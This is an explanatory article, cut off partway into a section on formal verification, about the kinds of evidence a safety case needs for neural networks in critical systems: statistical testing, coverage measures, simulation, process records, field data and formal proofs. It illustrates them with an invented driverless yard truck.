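# Evidence for the safety of neural networks in critical systems: testing, formal verification, field data and process records

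## What a safety case must show about a neural network, and why one kind of evidence is not enough

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Deep neural networks now do safety-critical work, such as detecting obstacles for a vehicle's brakes or reading medical scans, and anyone deploying one for such work needs a case that it fails rarely enough. Engineers developed the usual methods of making a safety case for software that people write line by line, and several of these methods do not work for software that learns its behaviour from examples.

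Safety cases were in use before neural networks became a concern in critical systems. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) starts its history with the British Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which replaced many detailed rules with a general goal and left companies to show why what they did was safe. In 1988 an accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's report on the accident, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risk to people to as low as reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in Britain now use safety cases.

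### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what someone asserts, the evidence is the test report, proof or record that supports it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In Stroud's example, the claim is that a particular BMW is roadworthy. The evidence is a certificate from the MOT test, the annual British inspection. The argument, which people rarely spell out, is that a competent garage checked the car against a national standard and that a car which passes will stay fit for about a year. One of the certificates Stroud shows, from April 2026, is a pass with two advisory notes, for a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. The certificate is good evidence, but a driver might still hesitate before a long motorway trip.

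ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on assurance, distinguishes valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "The car passed its inspection in April, so it is roadworthy in October" is not valid, because the car's condition could have changed since April. Adding the premise that the tyres have stayed intact brings the argument closer to valid, but that premise may well be false if there is a nail in a tyre.

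For larger systems, engineers draw the argument as a diagram. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which a vague top claim is broken into subclaims until each is definite enough for evidence to support or refute it. The notation allows only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, swapping its object for an equivalent one, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value, and attaching evidence directly. A rival notation, Goal Structuring Notation, uses goals, strategies and solutions for much the same purpose.

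### What training takes away

A deep neural network performs many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train an obstacle detector, engineers collect images and people label each with the right answer, but nobody ever writes down what a person looks like. An algorithm repeatedly runs the images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. The engineers use some labelled images (validation data) to check progress during training and keep a separate set (test data) to judge the finished network.

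In a conventional program, an auditor can trace a requirement such as "brake if an object is closer than five metres" to particular lines of code and read them. This is not possible for a neural network, where the training data has to stand in for the requirement. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, call a dataset at best an incomplete description of the problem. An auditor can inspect the network's weights but learns very little from reading them.

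The third loss is the ability to infer from one test how the system will behave on similar inputs. In ordinary code, an engineer can often see that every distance from three to five metres takes the same branch, so one test can stand in for many. Engineers cannot assume this of a neural network. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving vehicle project that ran a modified golf cart on rollers in a laboratory and put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. The cart's network often classified the whole panel as a bed. The engineers suspected that the white space around the picture was the cause. It is hard to think of a requirement that would have led a tester to check for this error.

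Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that learned systems break four assumptions of traditional safety engineering: that a human can take over, that the system behaves deterministically, which makes testing meaningful, that its operating context is well defined, and that its specification is complete and correct before it goes into use. Emergency braking, for example, has to happen faster than any driver could intervene. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the British nuclear regulator, still lists missing specifications, opaque decisions and the limits of testing among the main obstacles to assuring their safety.

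### A yard truck, and what "rarely enough" means

In an invented example, a driverless truck moves trailers around a fenced freight yard at low speed. A neural network uses camera images to classify the path ahead as clear or not clear, and the truck brakes when the output is "not clear". The network's weights stay fixed in service. (Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure systems that keep learning in use.) A much simpler emergency stop backs up the network. It uses a laser scanner at bumper height, connects directly to the brakes and has no learned parts. The truck's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it may operate, is this yard, by day or night, in any weather except snow.

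Each time something stands in the truck's path, there is a demand on the detector. If the network then reports a clear path, it has failed dangerously. The natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance of a dangerous failure on one randomly drawn demand. The owner wants to claim with 95% confidence that the network's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The engineers aim for 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), because a network right at the limit would fail too often in trials to support the claim.

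"Randomly drawn" needs a definition, since some demands are far more common than others. The operational profile is the probability with which each kind of input occurs in real use. Zhao and colleagues write it as $O_p(x)$ for an input $x$. With $f(x)$ for the right answer and $f_N(x)$ for the network's answer, the generalisation error is

$$G_N = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \cdot O_p(x).$$

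The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. If only dangerous errors count and the inputs are demands, the sum is the pfd.

Some made-up figures for the yard show how the sum behaves.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Network misses it | Emergency stop fails |
|---|---|---|---|
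| Person or object in clear view | 90% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| The same, in rain or at dusk | 9% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Person crouching, half hidden by a trailer | 1% | 1 in 200 | 3 in 10 |

The network's pfd is 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.09 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00014. This narrowly misses the engineers' goal but easily meets the owner's claim. The last row covers only 1% of demands but contributes more to the total than the first row, which covers 90%. If a new loading routine brings more people in among the trailers, so that the three shares become 55%, 25% and 20%, the pfd rises to about 0.00115, above the limit, even though the network's weights are unchanged. A pfd therefore applies to a network in a particular use, and it means very little if that use isn't stated.

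For a few small problems, one can compute the sum. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that checks a network at every point of a discretised input space against a formal ground truth, such as the tables of a Markov decision process (a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under chance). This leaves no gap between tested and untested inputs, as long as the inputs stay on the grid. Camera images have too many possible values for such a check. Even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. The same paper cites a comment in European aviation guidance that bounds from statistical learning theory are often too loose for large networks unless one has an unreasonable amount of training data. The pfd for the truck therefore has to be an estimate.

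### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in the assessor

Estimating the truck's pfd brings in a second kind of uncertainty, which is easily confused with the first because both are expressed as percentages. Even if we knew that the pfd was exactly 1 in 10,000, we wouldn't know whether the next demand would cause a failure. The pfd measures this uncertainty in the world, which is called aleatory. In practice, the assessor has only test results, some proofs and documents, and may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues call this doubt about the pfd epistemic uncertainty. Better evidence can reduce it without any change to the truck.

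The owner's claim therefore contains two numbers:

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \leq 10^{-3}) \geq 0.95.$$

The first number describes the truck, and the second describes how confident the assessor is entitled to be. The 95% means that the assessor's doubt, one minus the confidence, is at most 5%, not that the truck brakes correctly 95% of the time. The statement also does not specify how badly the truck might perform if the claim is false. It might miss one person in 900 or one in 5.

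### Dividing a target between the network and its backup

The truck will hit someone in the yard only if the network and the emergency stop both fail. Safety engineers call such a pair a one-out-of-two system, since one working channel is enough. The target for the network should come from the target for the pair. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems gain more learned parts, and they want the opposite shift. In the longer *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they recommend simple guards around learned components so that less depends on the components themselves.

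Suppose the yard's target is a double failure on at most 1 demand in 100,000. If the network and the emergency stop fail independently, the double-failure rate is the product of their individual failure rates. Averaged over all demands in the table, the emergency stop fails 0.93% of the time. If the network achieves its claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the product is about 0.9 in 100,000, just inside the target. With the network's actual rate of 0.00014, the product is about 0.13 in 100,000, well inside the target.

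That calculation assumes that the emergency stop is no more likely to fail on the demands that the network misses than on any others. The last column of the table shows that it is more likely to fail on them. For example, a person crouching half behind a trailer is hard for the camera to see, and the trailer's legs also get in the way of the laser. If the two channels fail independently within each row, the chance of a double failure, calculated row by row, is about 1.6 in 100,000. This is twelve times the product of the averages and over the target. The emergency stop fails on about one in nine of the demands that the network misses.

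Experiments with real programs also show that separately written versions do not fail independently. The golf-cart project's notes on diversity review a NASA-funded experiment with independently written versions of a missile-detection program, and a later study of a programming competition with many thousands of entries. On average, adding a second, different program improved the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by one or two orders of magnitude, much less than independence would predict. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem are difficult for everyone. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that two channels with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ each would give 10⁻⁸ together only if their failures were independent, which nobody is in a position to validate.

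A backup of a different physical type helps, since dusk affects a laser less than a camera, but it can still miss what the camera misses. The golf cart's laser monitor was meant to catch obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in the laboratory it failed to detect one there, or misjudged the distance. Retraining can also affect how well one channel covers for another's failures. In a separate trial, Bloomfield and colleagues took a network that classified computer traffic as clean or hostile and retrained it on more data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, yet 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had got right before were now wrong. If a second channel was weak on some of those items, the network's average accuracy would improve while the pair performed worse. The project did not study whether this happens in vehicles, and its engineers say only that they cannot rule it out.

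This is why Zhao and colleagues describe deriving a target for each channel from a target for the whole system as an open problem. For the truck, a sensible owner would test the emergency stop on the demands where the network is more likely to fail, and would seek separate evidence for the 1 in 1,000 claim.

### Four kinds of evidence

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues sort evidence by whether it comes from compliance, experience or analysis of the product. For a neural network, analysis of the product includes two very different activities, testing the network on examples and formally proving something about it. Separating them gives the four kinds of evidence in the table. The oracle in the table is the means of judging whether a test output was right, such as a human label or a reference sensor.

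| Evidence | Question it bears on | What it examines | What it assumes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often does the network fail on a chosen set of inputs? | Product | The inputs follow the operational profile; the oracle is right | Behaviour on kinds of input that nobody included; very low failure rates from a modest sample |
| Formal verification | Does a stated property hold for every input in a stated region? | Product | The property is the one that matters; the proof tool is correct | How often real inputs fall outside the region |
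| Process records | Did the team collect data, train and check in a sound way? | Process | Sound practice tends to produce networks that rarely fail | A failure rate for this network |
| Field data | How has the network behaved in real use? | Experience | Future use resembles past use; someone notices and logs the failures; the version is the same | Safety before the first deployment; rare failures until exposure is large |

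Each kind of evidence leaves a gap that more of the same kind cannot fill. Suppose the truck's network has handled 5,000 labelled demands without a miss. An assessor may worry that the images all come from one dry month, or that some of them were also in the training set and inflated the score. The labellers may have missed the same half-hidden people that the network missed. Changing a few pixels might also change the network's answer. Testing another 5,000 images from the same source would not resolve any of these worries.

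Other kinds of evidence can address these doubts. Records of where each image came from and when the team locked away the test set can show whether test images leaked into training. A year of logs from the yard shows whether real demands look like the test images. A proof of local robustness shows that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one, so it removes the doubt about small pixel changes, at least around the images it covers. Using several kinds of evidence helps because each removes doubts that the others leave. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) similarly acknowledges that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee but calls them crucial alongside verification and run-time monitoring.

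This happened on a small scale in the golf-cart project. Three problems appeared in the laboratory but never in the simulator: low detection rates for vehicles, a cart that would not speed up again after one brake command, and the blind-spot failure. Laboratory and simulator trials are both forms of testing, so they belong to the same row of the table. But the simulator left out how the bought-in equipment behaved, and only a different source of evidence could reveal that.

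Combining different kinds of evidence helps only if their weaknesses differ. Suppose the truck's team photographs the yard in July and writes a labelling guide that omits people who crouch. The team tests the network on the July photographs and proves local robustness around the same photographs. It then runs the network in shadow mode, recording its outputs on live images without letting them control the truck, and scores the recordings with the same guide. The three kinds of evidence agree, but none shows whether the network detects a crouching person, the demand most likely to kill someone. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists independence among the qualities to check in evidence, along with coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. In this example, a reviewer who checked the coverage of each item separately might find the gap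 three times without noticing that it is the same gap.

British nuclear practice tries to enforce the condition by rule. Stroud describes a justification with two legs, each a self-contained line of support for a claim. The first examines how well the manufacturer developed the product and makes up for any shortfalls. The second consists of checks independent of the manufacturer, such as code analysis and statistical testing. The same technique may not be claimed for both legs. But the rule covers only techniques, so it would not catch the problem with the July photographs, because testing, proof and shadow mode are different techniques. For a system that gets its behaviour from data, the assessor must also check whether both legs rely on the same images or labels.

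## Testing: random samples, coverage of cases, and simulation

Engineers test a neural network either to estimate how often it will fail in use or to find failures that they can fix or guard against. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call the first assessment testing and the second debug testing. Assessment testing needs a random sample of the demands the network will meet, while debug testing uses inputs that are likely to cause trouble. They knew of only two earlier works on machine learning that took the operational profile (how likely each demand is in use) into account when testing.

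Only assessment testing yields a failure rate. Suppose the yard truck's engineers write a search program that produces 10,000 difficult images, and the network misses the person in 300 of them. That 3% depends on the search program as much as on the network, because a better search would raise it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) report figures for this effect in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to force a wrong answer. As they raised a setting that made the attacks also favour variety in the network's internal activity, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35% on the same networks.

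A search for failures doesn't give a failure rate, even if it finds none. Rueß and Burton point out that such searches usually come with no stated level of confidence that failures are absent. Random sampling can estimate the rate, but it finds failures slowly, since a network with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000 fails only once per 10,000 demands on average.

### How many failure-free demands are enough

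Let $p$ be the network's pfd, and suppose that the test demands are independent of one another and come from the operational profile. The network handles one demand correctly with probability $1-p$, and $n$ demands in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The owner wants to rule out a pfd above 1 in 1,000. The engineers therefore choose $n$ so large that a network at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

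$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 10^{-3}$ this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the truck needs 2,995 failure-free demands. The number needed is approximately $3/p$, so the team would need about 30,000 such demands to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 in the same way.

The 95% here means that a network that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The owner's claim is slightly different because it concerns the probability that the network meets the target given the test result, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor initially treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 2,994 failure-free demands are enough, so the two interpretations require nearly the same number of demands. Other starting beliefs can change that number a great deal, and conservative Bayesian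 inference addresses this problem.

If the plan allows one failure, the engineers add the probability of exactly one failure to the left-hand side:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \leq 0.05.$$

Allowing one failure takes about 4,740 demands, and allowing two takes about 6,300. The team has to choose the plan before testing starts. Suppose it runs 2,995 demands, sees one failure, and only then decides to carry on to 4,740. A network exactly at the limit can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 demands or one in 4,740, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

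The longer plan is often better because good networks can fail tests too. With the pfd of 0.00014 worked out earlier for the yard, the truck's network would complete 2,995 demands without a failure only about 66% of the time, but would pass the 4,740-demand plan about 86% of the time. A network with a pfd of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum the owner allows, would pass the shorter test only 22% of the time.

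After a failed test, the engineers will probably retrain the network, and the new version needs a new sample because they have already studied the old images and perhaps trained on them. Even with fresh images, repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. If a team tries ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### Dependent frames, unrepresentative samples and missed failures

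The calculation counts independent demands, but successive camera frames show almost the same scene, so a network that misses a pallet in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the truck takes ten seconds to approach a pallet and records 30 frames per second. Ten such approaches give 3,000 frames, which would be enough if they were independent. If the network misses an object either in every frame of an approach or in none, the team has ten tests, and ten successes show only that the pfd is below 26%.

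Usually the dependence is partial. Statisticians often approximate the effective sample size as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $m$ is the number of frames per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures on two frames of the same approach. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 97 independent ones, and the limit on the pfd is about 3%. The team cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, so it is safer to count each approach once. Separate approaches can also resemble each other. If the yard has 40 demands a day, the team can collect 2,995 of them in 75 days, but they will mostly show one season and the same few workers in the same jackets.

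The sample also has to follow the operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. Both testers ran their tests correctly, and both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their cat and dog results by the real share of each animal.

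A larger sample does not help here. A million images with 900 cats in every 1,000 would still give 94%, with a smaller margin of error. Weighting works if the sample contains every kind of input that matters and the team knows how common each kind is in real use. The truck's team might not know how often people crouch between trailers, and any error in that share carries over into the estimated pfd.

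The third problem is that the oracle can be wrong. Suppose the truck's labellers notice only 80% of the network's dangerous failures, because they overlook some of the same half-hidden people that the network misses. The rate of recorded failures is then $0.8p$. After 2,995 demands with no recorded failure, the team can conclude only that $0.8p$ is at most $10^{-3}$. The limit on the pfd is therefore $1.25 \times 10^{-3}$, which is too high to support the claim. The team would need 3,744 demands with no recorded failure to support it.

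The 80% has to be the oracle's success rate on the network's failures, which may be far below its success rate in general. Labellers who find 99% of all people in the images might find only half of those that the network misses, since a person in deep shadow is hard for both. That would double the limit to 2 in 1,000. Testers can avoid much of this by placing a dummy at a known spot, so that nobody has to judge from the image whether something was there. An oracle can also err the other way and report a person where there is only a shadow. This seems harmless, as it makes the network look worse, but it tempts a team to recheck only the recorded failures. The rechecking removes false alarms and leaves the overlooked failures in place. (How a team organises its labelling is a matter for process evidence.)

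### Results for each condition

A test of the whole profile gives little evidence about its rare parts. The table below shows roughly how many demands of each kind a sample of 2,995 will contain. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to each row alone, assuming the truck passes every demand.

| Kind of demand | Expected number in the sample | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
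|---|---|---|
| Person or object in clear view | 2,695 | 0.11% |
| The same, in rain or at dusk | 270 | 1.1% |
| Person crouching, half hidden by a trailer | 30 | 9.5% |

If the network missed one crouching person in 20 and the other two rows stayed the same, its pfd would be about 0.0006, which would still meet the owner's claim. The test's 30 crouching demands would also have a 21% chance of producing no misses, so the test might not reveal the problem. Wiesbrock's pet example shows the same problem on a larger scale, with an overall accuracy of 90.7% but an error rate of 15% on dogs.

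An owner who cares about crouching people has to set a separate target and run separate tests for them. With 300 staged demands and no miss, the limit for that row falls to 1%. The team can then weight the rows by their real shares to get an overall figure, as long as it doesn't count the staged demands as random ones. If each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence and the tests are independent, all three hold together with only about 86% confidence.

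Such a table can't include conditions that nobody has thought of. This is the main reason to search for failures, even though the search doesn't produce a failure rate.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests have run. A line that no test has reached could contain any error at all, so the measure at least shows where testing is missing. *DeepXplore* (2017), a tool for testing neural networks, introduced a counterpart called neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test in the set $T$ pushes above a chosen threshold $t$:

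$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

A toy obstacle detector shows how this works. Its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are the contrast in the left and right halves of the image, from 0 to 1. An object is present in a half when the contrast there exceeds 0.5. The network has three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a), \quad h_3 = \max(0, a+b-1).$$

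It adds the three values and reports "not clear" if the sum exceeds 0.3. The threshold for coverage is 0.5. (Real tools first rescale each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1, which is unnecessary here.)

| Test | $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output | Neurons covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the left | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Not clear (correct) | 1 of 3 |
| Object on the right | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Not clear (correct) | 2 of 3 |
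| Bright, wide object | 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Not clear (correct) | 3 of 3 |
| Dull, wide object | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Clear (dangerous failure) | 3 of 3 |

The network passes the first three tests, which together reach full coverage. The fourth test reveals a dangerous failure but does not increase coverage, so a tester guided by coverage would have had no reason to run it.

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues on eight networks, sets of 100 images covered on average about 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. The network matters too. In *DeepXplore*, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks, while the test set for a malware detector reached 100%. The figures for digits don't fit Rueß and Burton's claim that a single test trivially achieves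 neuron coverage, though the claim may be close to true at a threshold of 0.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a dozen refinements that later researchers proposed, including these.

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Each of k sections of every neuron's output range |
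| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs outside a neuron's expected range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A place among the k most active neurons of the layer, for each neuron |
| Surprise coverage | Each band of distance between the network's activity on a test and its activity on the training data |
| Input distribution coverage | Combinations of features that a second network extracts from the inputs |

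### Does coverage track failures?

The early evidence for neuron coverage was that test sets with more adversarial images also had higher coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tests found failures because the search that generated them targeted adversarial images, and that coverage had little to do with it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares coverage with measures of how well networks withstand small changes to their inputs. On two image datasets, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure (between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with another.

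Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these early experiments. They generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images, using two attack methods modified to reward spreading activity over more neurons. They correlated coverage with the attacks' success rate in 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Only two combinations showed a strong positive correlation, both on the same small digit-recognition network, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 comparisons.

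Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a successful attack as a defect, which is quite different from missing a pedestrian in an ordinary photograph. Their method also made each attack trade success against variety, which may explain part of the negative correlation. They present the result as a lack of correlation and do not call coverage useless.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured seven coverage criteria on subsets of test data and also concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven test generation finds fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which change the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. But it also found that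 retraining on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had uncovered. The coverage-driven method therefore seems to find different kinds of failure, which is a reason to keep it as one search tool among several.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025. One of the better-controlled studies, from 2024, compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial images. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but coverage measured by neuron outputs did not. Another, from 2025, found that some criteria correlated with failures, but not consistently across test-set sizes, datasets and kinds of changed input. Neuron coverage rose with the number of different classes in a test set, so it measures some kind of variety.

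Kim and colleagues examined a newer criterion, Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. It needs no threshold, but it also has no maximum value, so a team can't tell when it has tested enough. It can also fall when someone adds tests. For example, a neuron with outputs of +10 and −10 on two tests has a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests. The criterion's designers therefore ignore any test that doesn't raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

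They also judged test sets by counting how many of 101 deliberately damaged versions of image classifiers each set exposed. The original test images exposed 44. A set made by slightly altering 1,000 of the 10,000 images, without changing the network's answers, exposed 46. The ranking used to show that Neural Coverage was the best criterion rested on the assumption that the altered set was weaker, so even this tiny difference is enough to undermine it.

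A safety case therefore cannot rely on a standard such as "95% neuron coverage". The percentage depends on the threshold and the network, and nobody has shown that networks tested to a given percentage fail less often in use. Neurons also aren't tied to requirements, so an uncovered neuron doesn't mean that a known function went untested. *ADEPT* (Burnham, 2026) describes the available implementations of coverage measures as highly fragmented and offers a common tool for running them. This may make comparisons easier, but it doesn't establish what score would be enough.

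Recent work has moved towards covering situations and hazards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testers should use the system's specifications and hazards, including known failure modes and the boundaries of safe operation, to judge whether they have tested enough. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that choose patterns of electrical stimulation for the nervous system. It compares eleven coverage measures, including some new ones that track how thoroughly tests explore the range of each safety limit on the output.

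For the truck, the team could list six features of a scene, such as light, rain and the person's posture, with three values each. These give 729 combinations, but 18 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values at least once. Rueß and Burton describe scenario coverage measures of this kind. With such a measure, the team knows when to stop, but the scenes cover only the listed features. Wiesbrock's objection also applies, because scenes chosen to cover combinations don't reflect how often each combination occurs, so they can't yield a failure rate.

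### Changed inputs and guided searches

Many searches for failures face the oracle problem, which is that someone has to supply the right answer for every new image. Metamorphic testing avoids this by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If the truck's network outputs "not clear" for a photograph of a person, it should do the same after a tester mirrors the image or darkens it a little. The tester needs only the rule that connects the two outputs, not a new label. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two such tools for driving. DeepTest shifts and distorts images and checks the predicted steering angle, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow to a real road scene.

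A metamorphic test can miss a failure. If the network overlooks a crouching person in both the original photograph and the darker copy, its answers agree and the network passes. The rule that the answers should agree may also be wrong, for example when the darkening goes so far that no camera could show the person. The copies are also not independent demands, so a team that makes ten altered versions of each of 5,000 photographs has 50,000 tests but still only 5,000 scenes.

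A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. The truck's engineers could describe a simulated scene by the person's distance and posture, the height of the sun and the position of the nearest trailer. They would then generate 50 random scenes, keep the ten in which the network came closest to reporting a clear path, vary those slightly, and repeat. After some rounds the search may find a scene where the network fails, such as a person crouching beside a trailer with a low sun behind them.

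The number of rounds it took has no bearing on the pfd, but the failure can still help the engineers estimate it. Suppose this combination occurs in 1 in 50,000 demands, according to yard records, and further tests show that the network misses the person every time. The combination then adds 0.00002 to the pfd. The engineers may want to fix the failure anyway, and they can add the combination to their table of conditions.

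### Simulation

A simulator lets the team test large numbers of scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage. The team can choose scenes by guided search, by covering combinations, or at random from a model of the yard, but only the random choice can give a failure rate. Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such a model, using automatic train operation as the example. Engineers list what can occur, such as signals, weather and people near the track, and state how often each occurs and how they depend on one another. An algorithm turns this into a full probability model, and testers draw scenes from it.

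A team can simulate rare scenes more often than they occur in real use and then weight the results to correct for this. If crouching people make up 1% of real demands but 50% of simulated ones, the team counts each miss of a crouching person as one fiftieth of a miss. Suppose 100,000 simulated demands include 50,000 with a crouching person, and the network misses 250 of them. These misses contribute 250 × 0.02 / 100,000, or 0.00005, to the pfd. This matches the figure for this row in the earlier table, but a purely random sample of the same size would have provided only about five misses for the estimate.

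However, this failure rate applies only to the simulated yard. If the simulated rain is too faint, a million more runs will only measure performance in faint rain more precisely. The golf-cart simulator also missed real problems, so the truck's team has to measure the gap between simulated and real sensor data.

One approach compares the sets of images as a whole. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which Harel-Canada and colleagues use to judge how natural their altered images look, passes two sets of images through a standard network and measures how far apart the resulting features are. A low distance means that the network produces similar features overall for both sets. It doesn't show that the truck's network will fail on the same scenes, which the safety case must establish.

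A more direct approach is to test matched pairs. The team stages 1,000 difficult demands in the yard with a dummy, rebuilds each one in the simulator, and runs the network on both versions. The invented results below show why the team should compare results for individual scenes as well as averages.

| | Simulator: miss | Simulator: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Yard: miss | 12 | 28 |
| Yard: detected | 18 | 942 |

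The simulator reproduces only 12 of the network's 40 real misses, although the overall miss rates are similar, at 4% of demands in the yard and 3% in the simulator. Under the zero-failure rule, it therefore acts like an oracle that catches 30% of failures. If the same share applied to ordinary demands, 2,995 failure-free runs in the simulator would bound the real pfd at about 3.3 in 1,000, over three times the owner's target. Because the 30% is based on 40 misses, the true share could be as low as 18% at 95% confidence, which would raise the bound to about 5.5 in 1,000.

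The engineers can also use the 28 misses that occurred only in the yard to improve the simulator. If most of them involve wet ground, for instance, the simulated reflections are a likely cause. After correcting the reflections, the team should stage a new set of pairs, because a simulator adjusted to reproduce the first 40 misses will do well on those.

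## Formal verification: what can be proved about a network, and how a proof bears on its failure rate

Formal verification can establish how a network behaves on every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone ran. The program that does this, called a verifier, takes the network, a region of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have. For the yard truck, the region might contain every image whose pixel values are each within 0.02 of those in a particular photograph of a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. This region is a box with one dimension per pixel. The property would be that the network reports "not clear" for every image in the box, which is an example of local robustness.

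A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the region for which the property fails), or leaves the question undecided, usually because it runs out of time. A safety case has to treat an undecided region as unproved, although the network may well behave correctly there.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

The following network has one input and two neurons, each of which applies the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

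$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \leq x \leq 1.$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest way to check this is interval arithmetic, which carries the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method cannot prove the property.

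The property still holds. An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it computes a separate range for each neuron without recording that both depend on the same $x$.

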